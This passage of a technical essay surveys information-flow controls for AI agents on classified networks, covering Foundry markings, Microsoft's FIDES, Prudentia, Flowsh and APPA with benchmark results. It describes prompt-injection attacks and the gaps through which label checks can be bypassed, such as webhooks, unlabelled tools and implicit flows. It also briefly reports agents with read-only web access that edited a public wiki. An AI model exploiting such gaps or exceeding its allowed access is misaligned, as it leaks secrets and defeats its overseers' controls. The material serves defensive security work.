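Foundry's closest equivalent to the send test is its control on scheduled exports to outside systems. Palantir's *Exports* describes a list of permitted markings for each destination. If a dataset carries a marking not on the list, Foundry blocks the export. In the notation of the first section, this check is E ≥ D, with E written as the list of permitted markings and D taken from the dataset's inherited label. Turning exports on requires both the connection's owner and an information security officer (one person can hold both roles), but later additions to the list do not need the officer's approval.

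Foundry can run the check only when it can tell which data is about to leave, and in some workflows it can't. Before those workflows can use a destination, an administrator has to allow exports "without markings validations". These workflows include functions that call a webhook, a web address that receives data from another program. Agents on Foundry can call functions, so an agent can use one that calls a webhook to send data out of the platform without Foundry checking the data's markings.

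Data is harder to protect when developers use outside coding assistants. Palantir provides a Model Context Protocol server that lets developers query Foundry from assistants such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot. When the assistant runs on the developer's own computer, the tool outputs go to its model provider, which is Anthropic for Claude Code and Microsoft for Copilot. Palantir leaves this use off until an administrator enables it. After that, according to Palantir's *Data governance*, how the data is protected depends on the customer's contract with the model provider.

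A marking still has some effect here because the assistant logs in as the developer. If she lacks the ORCA marking, the assistant cannot fetch ORCA material, so it cannot send it to Anthropic or Microsoft. But if she holds the marking, Foundry releases the data to her computer, and the assistant passes it on. Foundry checks the data's label against her clearance but not against the model provider's. An organisation can prevent this by leaving local use off, or by keeping Foundry on a network that cannot reach the provider. Either measure also blocks harmless queries, as enclawed's host list does.

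Material can also lose its label when the assistant writes it back to Foundry. The assistant can create new datasets there but can't change or delete existing ones. If it writes what it has learned into a new dataset with no recorded inputs, the dataset inherits no classification. Foundry then requires the person creating the dataset to choose one, so the protection depends on that person remembering where the text came from.

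Models inside the platform may also run on another company's computers. Palantir promises in *AIP security and privacy* that these hosts keep no customer data, do not train on it and give their staff no access to prompts or replies. This is much stronger protection than an unknown contract with a coding assistant's provider. But under the clearance egress rule, the host must still be authorised for the level of the data, even if it deletes the data immediately.

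### Evidence from outside Palantir

Everything so far about how Foundry's markings behave comes from Palantir. There is little outside evidence, and the most striking piece concerns a larger system, the NGC2 prototype, which Anduril led with Palantir among its partners. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote a memo calling its security "very high risk". Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could reach all the applications and data regardless of clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did.

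BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025) reports that the companies disputed how much this mattered. Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, and Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. The Army's chief information officer described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing such problems. The memo is therefore weak evidence about markings, but it shows that a system can include Palantir's software and still fail to enforce clearances.

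Inherited labels give no protection if the code that checks them is wrong. A flaw that Palantir itself reported is more direct evidence of this. Intruder's *CVE 2023 22833* lists a bug in some Foundry versions that let logged-in users bypass discretionary or mandatory controls under certain circumstances. The bug has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10.

Palantir's *Security and governance* points customers to reports of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. These tests can find bugs like the 2023 one, but they do not measure an agent's spill rate.

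### Who assigns the markings, and what a wrong one costs

Foundry can compute the label of a derived dataset, but a person has to label the original, and derived datasets inherit any mistake. If an officer marks a Top Secret table as Secret, every report built from it may be marked Secret too, and every check will pass. If she marks a Secret table as Top Secret, all the derived data immediately becomes unavailable to colleagues cleared only for Secret, who may lose a report they need during an operation.

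Raising a marking that was too low is quick inside Foundry, because the new marking applies to the dataset's whole history and everything derived from it. The new marking has no effect on copies that an export job or a coding assistant has already sent outside Foundry.

Lowering a label is declassification, and in Foundry engineers often do it in code, with a program that removes the sensitive parts of a dataset and then drops the marking from the output. Palantir's *Guidance on removing markings* recommends that a reviewer approve every change to such a program, and that the program select columns known to be safe, such as job title and department, instead of deleting sensitive ones, such as first and last name. Otherwise, if a colleague later adds a column of home addresses to the source, the program will pass the addresses through without a marking.

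Specially designated officials make the first classification decision for national security information, and the US Defense Department has hundreds of them. In an August 2026 notice to industry, the department acknowledged that their outdated software led to high error rates and frequent over-classification. It also reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

On 5 October Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered a pilot that will use AI for this work. Lawrence reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) that a small-scale deployment would begin within six months. The pilot uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If it succeeds, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. The Pentagon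 did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use. On 24 November Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) said the aim was to make a growing volume of classified material easier to manage.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and help allies get information sooner. He thought most information was not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he also warned that AI could misclassify material faster than people do, and that people might not notice the mistake until the material reached an ally with weaker security. Faster declassification is also risky because an adversary can piece together a secret from several documents that are harmless on their own. An AI system that judges one document at a time would miss this, as the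 join does.

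## Microsoft's FIDES: checking labels before each tool call

Unlike enclawed and Foundry, FIDES keeps a running label for everything an agent has read so far in a task. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built the system at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). The name stands for Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System. "Deterministic" means ordinary code makes each decision by comparing labels, so the same labels always lead to the same decision.

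FIDES was designed mainly to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if the user had written them. FIDES can also handle classified data, and it includes a working version of the send test. It has no read test, because Costa and colleagues trust the user and don't check what she may see.

### One turn of the loop

FIDES is a planner, the part of an agent's software that passes messages between the model and the tools. One turn goes like this:

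1. The planner sends the model the conversation so far. The model's reply gets the join of the labels of everything in that conversation, because the software can't tell which parts the model used.
2. If the reply requests a tool call, the call and the arguments that the model wrote get the reply's label.
3. A policy engine compares these labels with the policy for that tool. If the call fails, the tool does not run. The model receives a message about the violation and can try something else.
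4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result gets the join of the labels of the call, the arguments and all the stored data that the tool may read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label.
5. The result enters the conversation, and the context label becomes the join of its old value and the result's label.

FIDES uses the update rule from the first section, C ⊕ E, with finer labels. A tool can label each field of its result separately, so an email's date can be public even if its body is not.

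Two defaults would need changing on a classified network. FIDES normally treats the user's request as public, so if an analyst types an ORCA detail into it, the task starts with too low a label. FIDES also has no check at step 1, where the clearance egress rule requires one, because Costa and colleagues assume no adversary sees the data sent to the model.

### Labels as lists of readers

FIDES works with any set of labels that has a join, so an organisation could use levels and compartments directly. Costa and colleagues also describe another kind of confidentiality label, which is simply the set of people who may read a document. A document with fewer readers has a higher label:

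S₁ dominates S₂ exactly when S₁ ⊆ S₂.

The join of two labels is then their intersection. In their example, users A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Text derived from both gets the label

{A, B, C} ⊕ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

An agent may send a summary of the two documents to B or C, but not to a group chat that includes A, who may not see the second document. The lowest label is the set of all users, meaning the data is public. The highest is the empty set, which an agent reaches if it reads one file that only A may see and another that only D may see.

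Clearances can easily be converted to reader lists by assigning each document the set of users whose labels dominate its own. A user's label dominates the join of two documents' labels exactly when it dominates both, so the readers of the join are the users who may read both documents. Reader lists can also record need to know, which levels and compartments can't. For example, the list for a personnel file can leave out a cleared officer who has no reason to open it. But somebody has to keep the lists current as people change jobs.

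Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to him. After the agent reads both emails, any reply it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send him the reply.

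A list of people leaves out the systems that carry the message. Suppose the analyst's agent emails an ORCA summary to a cleared colleague through an Unclassified mail server. Everyone who receives the email is on the reader list, but the server isn't authorised to hold the summary, so this is a spill. To catch it, the software must treat the server as a reader too.

### Secrecy and injected instructions

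FIDES has two basic policies, and only the confidentiality policy corresponds to clearance. This policy lets a tool call send an argument through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the argument. If R is the set of the channel's readers and S is the argument's label, which lists its permitted readers, the condition is R ⊆ S. This is the send test, E ≥ D, written with reader lists.

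The integrity policy uses a second label, either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted. A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, runs only if the decision to make it and all its arguments come from trusted material. Once the agent has read an email from a stranger, it can no longer transfer money, whatever the email said.

An organisation needs both the integrity policy and the confidentiality policy. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an ORCA document telling the agent to send a colleague a false delivery date. The colleague is cleared for everything in the message, so the confidentiality policy allows it and only the integrity policy can stop it. But an agent that has read only trusted Secret files may still post their contents on a public website by mistake, which the integrity policy allows. Costa and colleagues point out that the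 confidentiality policy also limits the damage from an injection when it can't prevent one. An attacker who controls the agent still can't use it to send data to people who have no right to it.

The paper also describes a looser combination, called robust declassification, which permits a disclosure that breaks the confidentiality policy as long as the context is trusted, on the assumption that the user intended it. That is reasonable for an office worker sharing her own calendar, but it doesn't work for clearances, because a Secret user has no authority to release Secret material just by asking for it.

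### A permitted tool with a hidden source

The analyst from the first section, whose label is (2, {ORCA}), now gets a fourth tool, which writes reports on delayed shipments. She may use it because its endpoint has the same label. To explain a delay, the tool queries the ORCA logistics database and, through its own service account, the Top Secret registry of intelligence sources. It returns a one-paragraph summary.

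The agent makes only one call, to an endpoint that the analyst is cleared for. The tool does its registry lookup on another machine, and that lookup never reaches the agent's tool dispatch. If the software gives the summary the endpoint's label, the context becomes (2, {ORCA}) and the analyst reads Top Secret information even though every check passed.

FIDES instead joins the labels of everything the tool may read. The request is Unclassified, so the summary's label is

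(0, ∅) ⊕ (2, {ORCA}) ⊕ (3, ∅) = (3, {ORCA}).

Neither source alone has this label, and the analyst's clearance does not dominate it. The software would still show her the summary, because FIDES by default treats the final answer to the user as harmless and does not check it. Costa and colleagues say that the policy engine can check every planner action where this default is unsuitable, and the final answer is one of those actions. Refusing the call before it runs would be safer. The list of what a tool may read exists before the tool runs, so an administrator can set the endpoint's label to (3, {ORCA}), and the ordinary read test will then fail.

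This depends on the list being complete. If whoever registered the tool listed the logistics database but not the registry, the formula gives (2, {ORCA}) again. The log will record a permitted call and a correctly computed join, with no sign of a spill.

A complete list has a drawback too. The label covers everything the tool *may* read, so the analyst can't use the tool even for delays unrelated to the registry. One remedy is to split the tool in two. Another is to have the tool label each result according to the sources it actually read. Microsoft has built a prototype of this for the Model Context Protocol, which puts labels in a metadata field of each request and reply. A report based only on the logistics database would then be labeled (2, {ORCA}), and the analyst could read it. The agent's software has to rely on the tool to report its sources correctly, and must check the label before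 sending the result anywhere. Even a correct refusal reveals to the analyst that the registry was involved in that particular delay.

### Label creep

As an agent's context label rises, the agent is permitted fewer and fewer tool calls, a problem security researchers call label creep. Reader lists have the same problem, because each new document can remove names from the list but never add any.

Costa and colleagues measured how the checks affect a basic planner that tracks labels but cannot keep data out of the context. In a simulated Slack workspace, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 93% of its tasks with the checks off and 20% with them on. Many of the tools there require a trusted context, and the context becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads one untrusted message.

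FIDES reduces label creep mainly by hiding tool results from the model. When a tool returns content that would raise the context label, the planner stores it in memory and gives the model only a name for it, such as `#read_record_0`. The model can use this name as an argument in a later call, and the planner substitutes the real content before it checks the call. The content keeps its own label, and the context label does not change.

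Suppose the analyst asks her agent to copy a shipment record into an ORCA planning folder and then look up a ferry timetable on the web. Under the plain rule, reading the record would block the web search. If the record is hidden from the model, the context stays Unclassified and the search runs. If the model puts `#read_record_0` into the search query, that argument has the label (2, {ORCA}), so the call fails.

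Hiding records from the planner also reduces the data that the model's host receives. An organisation could use a commercial model as the planner and keep the hidden records on its own machines, provided nothing secret entered the planner's context.

The names and structure of hidden results can still reveal information. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. The planner hides every channel name and message, but the model can still do this by counting the hidden entries in each list. If a count is itself secret, such as the number of shipments, the person labelling the data has to put the high label on the whole list, not only on its entries.

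### A second model, and answers of one bit

The planner can move hidden results around but can't read them. To summarise a hidden email, it passes the email to a second model that has no tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. An instruction planted in the email may distort the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call. The summary goes into a new variable whose label covers everything the second model read.

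In other tasks, the planner's next step depends on the hidden data. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar entry whenever one of her emails proposes a meeting, the planner has to find out whether any of them does. It could open the emails, but that would raise the context label. FIDES also lets it ask the second model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. The software enforces the restriction while the model generates its answer, so the model can't output any other text.

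FIDES records the type of each answer in the answer's label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a list to free text. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer but block free text from the same source.

This works better against injected instructions than for secrecy. An attacker can hardly fit a command into a single bit, but that bit can reveal a whole secret, such as whether the registry lists a source in a given port. Together, the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one record from about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Letting such an answer into a lower context is declassification, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. On a classified system, an authorised official would have to approve the question and limit how often the agent may ask it.

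### What the choice of calls can reveal

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which roughly means that secret data never affects the content of what the agent writes to public places. Secret data can still affect which calls the agent makes.

To state this precisely, write d₁ ~ d₂ if two versions of the stored data agree on everything public and may differ in what is secret. Let g be the effect of one particular sequence of calls. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every sequence the agent may follow,

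if d₁ ~ d₂, then g(d₁) ~ g(d₂).

The stronger property is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. Let F be the effect of letting the agent choose its own calls after seeing the data. Noninterference requires that

if d₁ ~ d₂, then F(d₁) ~ F(d₂).

If the sequence of calls depends on secret data, the calls can reveal that data even when their arguments are public. Suppose the analyst's agent looks up the number of a port's weather station on the web. Because the web is untrusted, the planner stores the number in a variable, with a public confidentiality label. The agent then opens the logistics database, which raises its context to (2, {ORCA}), and requests a forecast from a public weather service only if a shipment is due. The confidentiality policy allows the call because its only argument, the station number, is still public. But anyone watching the weather service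 can infer that a shipment is coming. This is Denning's implicit flow, and it satisfies explicit secrecy because the request has the same content whatever the database holds.

The rule in the first section would block this call, because it sets D to the context label and ignores where the argument came from. FIDES labels each argument separately, which restores some of the access lost under that rule but also allows this leak. An organisation that finds the leak unacceptable could write a policy that also checks the label of the call itself, which is (2, {ORCA}) here.

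Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as too restrictive for ordinary agents because, they say, it would essentially forbid any call that may write to a public place after any call that may read something secret. An assistant that had read one confidential calendar entry could not then post a public notice, even about something unrelated. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy tracker for phones, made the same compromise. The compromise seems right for an office assistant. In an intelligence agency, where the timing of a weather query may matter, the stricter rule may be justified even though it blocks useful work. Neither property, as they model it, covers clues such as response times or the size of network packets.

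### The AgentDojo results of 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The attacker plants text that names the agent's own tools and tells the agent to misuse them.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner without checks. FIDES without checks still allowed 21, because the model could open hidden text and follow the instructions in it. With the policies switched on, no attack succeeded against either planner. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, but inspection showed that none was a real success.) So the security guarantee comes from the policy checks, and the hidden variables mainly help the agent complete its tasks despite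 the checks. The table gives the average share of tasks that each planner completed when there were no attacks.

| Model | Policy checks | Basic planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | off | 84% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | on | 42% | 50% |
| o1 | off | 84% | 78% |
| o1 | on | 44% | 61% |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. But FIDES did worse than the basic planner on travel tasks with both models, because most travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway, and the models sometimes mishandled the variables.

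Among their main findings, Costa and colleagues report that the extra machinery lowers o1's utility by only 6.3 points with the checks off. With GPT-4o, the loss was 23.7 points. A buyer would care more about the gap between an unprotected agent and a protected one. For o1, utility was 84% without protection and 61% with it. Some of that gap is intentional, since several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, which the integrity policy is meant to prevent.

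These results are good evidence about prompt injection but weak evidence about clearances. AgentDojo has no classification labels, so the researchers inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients. They hid tool results only when the data was untrusted, not when it was confidential, and they did not use restricted answers. Most message-sending tools also ran under robust declassification, which let a trusted context override the confidentiality policy. Nobody has yet published a comparable count of the tasks an agent can finish when a Secret user works with Secret data and the send test has no exceptions.

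### Prudentia and the number of approvals

Most commercial agents ask a person before they do anything consequential. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argued that earlier tests were unfair because they let the unprotected agent act as though a person had approved every call, while the protected agent had to finish without any approvals. They proposed counting the approvals. If the labels show that a call complies with the policy, nobody needs to approve it for security reasons, and people who see fewer prompts are less likely to approve them without reading.

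Prudentia is an agent that runs on top of FIDES and leaves its label checks unchanged. FIDES doesn't show the model its policies, so the model may open a hidden email unnecessarily and lose access to tools it needs later. Prudentia includes each tool's policy in the tool's description and shows the model its own context label. Before opening a variable, the model has to write a plan that explains why this is necessary and lists the calls that will follow. It can also prompt the user to endorse the data, which means declaring it trusted. If a harmless but untrusted email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving each task separately.

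The table shows AgentDojo results with GPT-5, the newest model Kolluri and colleagues tested. Approvals are the total over all tasks the agent completed.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| Basic with label checks | 43% | 72% | 40 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 73% | 80% | 7 |

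Prudentia completed almost as many tasks by itself as it did with unlimited help. Without approvals, it also did better than FIDES on two smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini. With the older GPT-4o, it completed 43% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES, so the method needs a model that can take the rules into account when it plans. It also costs more to run because its inputs are longer. On office tasks with GPT-4o, they averaged about 22,400 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with about 8,600 for FIDES.

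On WASP, a second benchmark in which agents browse copies of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Attacks diverted the basic agent from its task in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. But the user tasks involved only commenting on and upvoting posts, so Prudentia never had to open any hidden text.

Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for confidentiality labels. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users lower the label of a whole document, but decided that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation. Users approve individual calls instead. This is sensible in an office, where Alex can probably judge whether Marco may see the sales figures. But the analyst has no authority to approve sending ORCA material to a search engine. An agency would have to refuse such calls or refer them to an official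 who can declassify the material. The approval counts above therefore don't carry over to the send test, because the user would lack the authority to give many of those approvals.

### Release in the Agent Framework

FIDES has been available to developers since May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker files a report with a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so changes its context from public to private. The commenting tool accepts only a public context, so the software blocks the comment.

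The cap on the commenting tool is a send test. The release has no equivalent test for reads, so the agent in the example was free to read the passwords. If the user weren't cleared for that file, reading it would already be a violation. The built-in confidentiality labels are public, private and user identity, in ascending order. They have no compartments, so an organisation can't express ORCA with them.

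The default for unlabelled results is also risky for secrets. Microsoft's documentation says that the output of an unlabelled tool is treated as untrusted but public, and describes this as failing closed. That is true for integrity, because an untrusted result blocks sensitive actions, but for confidentiality the default fails open. If a developer forgets to label the delay-report tool, its Top Secret summary enters the context as public, and the agent is then allowed to post it anywhere. Operators can set a higher default, and should do so on a classified system. They can also have the software ask the user to approve a violation instead of blocking it, which raises the same question of authority as Prudentia's prompts.

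Microsoft's work on the Model Context Protocol comes closer to a real clearance check. In its example policy for posting to a Teams channel, the software looks up the channel's members at call time and compares them with the message's permitted readers. If a member isn't a permitted reader, the software asks the user and names that person. The policy skips this comparison when the context is trusted, so it too would need to be stricter to enforce clearances. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental label tracking for selected GitHub tools.

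A label check also can't protect an agent from its own software. On 17 November someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Agent Framework package. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that they stole cloud and GitHub credentials as soon as Python started. The package index no longer carries them, but on 25 November Microsoft (2026) said the project's code repository would stay offline until the company was confident it was safe.

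### Labels through a model are still coarse

Hidden variables postpone label creep, but they do not help once the model has to read what they contain. If every output takes the labels of everything the model has read, then after enough steps all the data has every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several US universities and other organisations, calls this label explosion and identifies it as an open problem for information-flow control in agents.

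It suggests three lines of research. Software could attach to each output an estimate of how much information it carries about each source. Software could also remove or alter a source and test whether the agent's actions change. Or researchers could study the model's internal workings closely enough to trace which inputs produced an output.

An estimate is hard to use with clearances, because a user's clearance either dominates a label or doesn't. If software estimated that 2% of a sentence's content came from a Top Secret file, an official would still have to decide whether a user with a Secret clearance could read the sentence, since that 2% might be the name of the source.

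Removing sources is more promising if the model then answers again without them. Costa and colleagues mention earlier work by Siddiqui and colleagues in which the software finds the messages that influenced the model's response, then has the model respond again using only those messages. If the Top Secret file is not among them, the model never sees it on the second attempt, which is a much stronger reason for a lower label than an estimate of influence. A small implicit flow remains, because the software processed the secret file when selecting the messages.

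The position paper also discusses how large a labelled piece of context should be. Programs have variables and files, but a model reads one stream of tokens, with no natural boundary between a secret and the sentence around it. The paper suggests using the boundaries between messages, or labelling web text by its source site. A message boundary would not help with a Secret report that contains one Top Secret sentence, unless the writer had marked that sentence separately.

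## Shell commands, unlabelled tools and later requests

FIDES needs a list of what each tool may read, and it tracks labels only within one task. But a single shell command can open hundreds of files, many tools come with no labels, and an agent with a memory can reuse data it read in an earlier task. Three research systems from 2026 each address one of these problems. Flowsh follows labels through shell commands, APPA accepts unlabelled tools, and SPA keeps labels on data that an agent saves for later requests.

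### Inside a shell command

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Checking a call before it runs requires knowing what it will do, but the text of a shell command often doesn't show that. For example, `bash report.sh` doesn't show which files the script opens or which servers it contacts.

A command can also move data without the model reading it. Suppose the analyst's agent runs `cp orca.csv notes.csv`, which copies an ORCA file. The context label stays Unclassified because the model hasn't read the contents, and the new file has no label. A later command could post `notes.csv` on the web.

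Coding agents usually deal with this by asking the user to approve commands or by limiting commands to fixed lists of files and servers. According to Anthropic, users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and become less attentive as the prompts accumulate. Fixed lists, like enclawed's host list, don't take into account what the agent has already read.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, let the command run and watch what it does. Several of them also worked on FIDES. One command goes like this:

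1. Flowsh starts the command in a sandbox that can reach the outside only through monitored files and a network proxy. The command gets its own label, which starts as the agent's context label.
2. Whenever the command, or any program it starts, opens a file, a monitor in the operating system reports this. Flowsh joins the file's label to the command's label.
3. When the command tries to contact a server, the proxy holds the request while Flowsh checks whether data with the command's current label may go there. If not, the request never leaves the machine. If it may, Flowsh joins the server's label to the command's label before any reply arrives.
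4. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh checks them against the command's final label. It then applies them or asks the user to accept or discard them all.
5. The command's text output and every file it changed get the final label. Flowsh stores each file's label on disk with the file, so later commands and sessions can use it.

If the command opened files with labels F₁ to Fₙ and contacted servers with labels E₁ to Eₘ, its final label is

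C ⊕ F₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Fₙ ⊕ E₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Eₘ,

joined with the labels of any hidden variables in the command. In the example, `notes.csv` gets the label (2, {ORCA}), and a command that reads it next week can't post it on the web.

Flowsh can check file changes at the end because it can still discard them, but it can't recall a network request. It treats even a request to read a web page as sending data, since the server can record the address requested. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents had read-only web access but still edited a public wiki and exchanged messages with other agents.

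The tracking is coarse. Opening a file counts as reading all of it. If a command writes a harmless log and then opens an ORCA file, the log gets the ORCA label, because Flowsh applies the command's final label to every file it wrote. If the monitor loses a record, Flowsh assumes the command may have read anything and gives it the highest label.

### What Flowsh assumes about missing labels

The administrator chooses a default label for files that have no stored label. In the experiments, this default made such files readable only by the user, so a command that had read one could not freely send data out. That is safer than the default in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which treats unlabelled results as public. But the experiments also labelled replies from servers as public. If an organisation kept this setting and forgot to list its ORCA database, the agent could download ORCA records as public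 data.

Flowsh's built-in labels are lists of permitted readers, and Flowsh adds the requesting user to every list. If a command combines a file that only Alice may read with one that only Bob may read, the intersection is empty, but Flowsh treats the result as readable by the user. The read test can therefore never fail. An organisation can supply its own functions for comparing and joining labels, so it could use levels and compartments instead. It would still have to add a check on the user's clearance before a command opens a file.

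### Approvals and completed tasks

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh on 17 office and programming tasks of their own, with simulated email, calendars and code repositories, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of shell tasks. The agent used GPT-6.2 Sol and tried each task three times. In one setting, an ideal approver refused only calls that an attacker had influenced. In the other, nobody could approve anything. They compared Flowsh with an agent without restrictions, a sandbox modelled on Claude Code's, and a version that tracked only the agent's context and treated all shell output as secret and untrusted.

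| System | Own tasks, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Own tasks, no approver | Terminal-Bench, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% |
| Sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 64.4% | 10.0 | 64.8% |
| Context label only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 67.8% | 9.4 | 21.3% |
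| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% |

The researchers also planted malicious instructions in 19 variants of their own tasks, and assumed that once the model had read them, the attacker controlled it completely. Without an approver, all 51 attacks on the unrestricted agent succeeded, and none of the 40 attacks on Flowsh did.

These figures overstate how well Flowsh would work for secrecy. Flowsh completed all 15 runs that used confidential but trusted data, with no approvals, but the policy allowed a trusted context to send confidential data anywhere. FIDES calls this exemption robust declassification, and it is unsuitable for clearances. When the data was both confidential and untrusted, the exemption did not apply, and Flowsh completed 6 of 27 runs without the approver and 21 with it. In one run without the approver, the agent had to invite colleagues to a meeting whose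 date came from an email they weren't allowed to read, so it asked the user to confirm the date and didn't send the invitation. An agent handling ORCA material would face this kind of obstacle all the time.

Terminal-Bench is an even weaker test of secrecy, because the researchers labelled its files as public. Twenty-one runs failed because they needed a server or virtual machine to keep running, and Flowsh stops every process when a command ends. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer than they did without restrictions.

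### Tools that nobody has labelled

Giving an unlabelled tool a low label by default lets secrets out, while a high default blocks most calls after the agent has used the tool once. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead records the label as unknown and leaves it unresolved until a call depends on it. The idea comes from gradual typing, which lets programmers add type declarations to a program a few at a time.

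APPA gives data a partial label (L, Q). L is the join of all the labels it knows, and Q is the set of sources whose labels it doesn't. Two partial labels combine like this:

(L₁, Q₁) ⊕ (L₂, Q₂) = (L₁ ⊕ L₂, Q₁ ∪ Q₂).

Suppose nobody has labelled the analyst's delay-report tool, which reads from the ORCA database and the Top Secret registry. Her agent, whose context is still Unclassified, uses the tool and then tries to email a summary to a supplier.

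1. The report arrives. L stays at (0, ∅), and APPA adds the tool to Q.
2. The agent compares dates and drafts the summary. The draft has the same partial label, and nothing stops the agent because no check needs the missing part yet.
3. The agent requests the email. If x is the report's unknown label, the supplier's address must satisfy E ≥ L ⊕ x, which holds exactly when E ≥ L and E ≥ x. The address passes the first comparison, so the decision depends on x.
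4. APPA looks for a cast, which is approved code that determines a source's label, for example by looking up the tool in a register. If the cast returns (3, {ORCA}), APPA refuses the call.
5. If there is no cast for this tool, or the cast fails, APPA also refuses the call.

In step 5, APPA fails closed by blocking the call. Allowing it would amount to assuming that x is Unclassified, as a public default does. Blocking is safer because nobody can take back a sent email, whereas an administrator can label the tool later and let the agent try again.

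The administrator also limits how permissive a cast can be. For example, a cast for logistics tools might be barred from assigning a label below (2, {ORCA}). A faulty cast could still mark a Top Secret report as Secret, but it could not release it to the public. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no cast can lower L. They also prove that any call APPA allows would also pass if every tool had a complete label, provided each cast returns a label at least as strict as the true one. A language model that guesses labels from the text can't guarantee this.

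Postponing the question works better for the send test than for the read test. By step 2 the Top Secret report is already in the model's context, and therefore on the computers that run the model. But APPA can check the reply to the user as it checks any other message, so it would have to settle the label before showing her the report. FIDES skips this check by default.

### A call that reads and sends

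APPA also fixes a weakness in the basic clearance egress rule, which labels the data in a call with the context label C. This label is too low if the tool fetches secret data and sends it in the same call. For example, one tool in the researchers' tests, `share_legal_packet`, reads a confidential finance file and emails it to an outside lawyer. If the agent hasn't yet read anything secret, E ≥ C holds and the rule allows the file to be sent.

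APPA prevents this by including d, the label of what the tool is declared to read:

E ≥ C ⊕ d.

It then checks the actual result before adding it to the context, in case the tool returned something it hadn't declared. This second check can keep the result away from the model, but it can't undo an action the tool has already taken, such as sending an email.

When APPA refuses a call, it lists what could make the call possible. Approved code may be able to remove the secret parts, or an authority may approve that one call with exactly those arguments. The authority can be an official with the power to declassify, so this approach suits classified work better than Prudentia's prompts to the user. Reading more data never makes a refused call possible, because a join can only stay the same or rise.

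The agent can also do the sensitive reading in a temporary copy of itself, which starts with the same context label. The copy returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no or a number within a range, and the rest of what it reads never enters the original context. The fixed form does not declassify the answer, so the administrator has to decide its label.

### How much work APPA preserves

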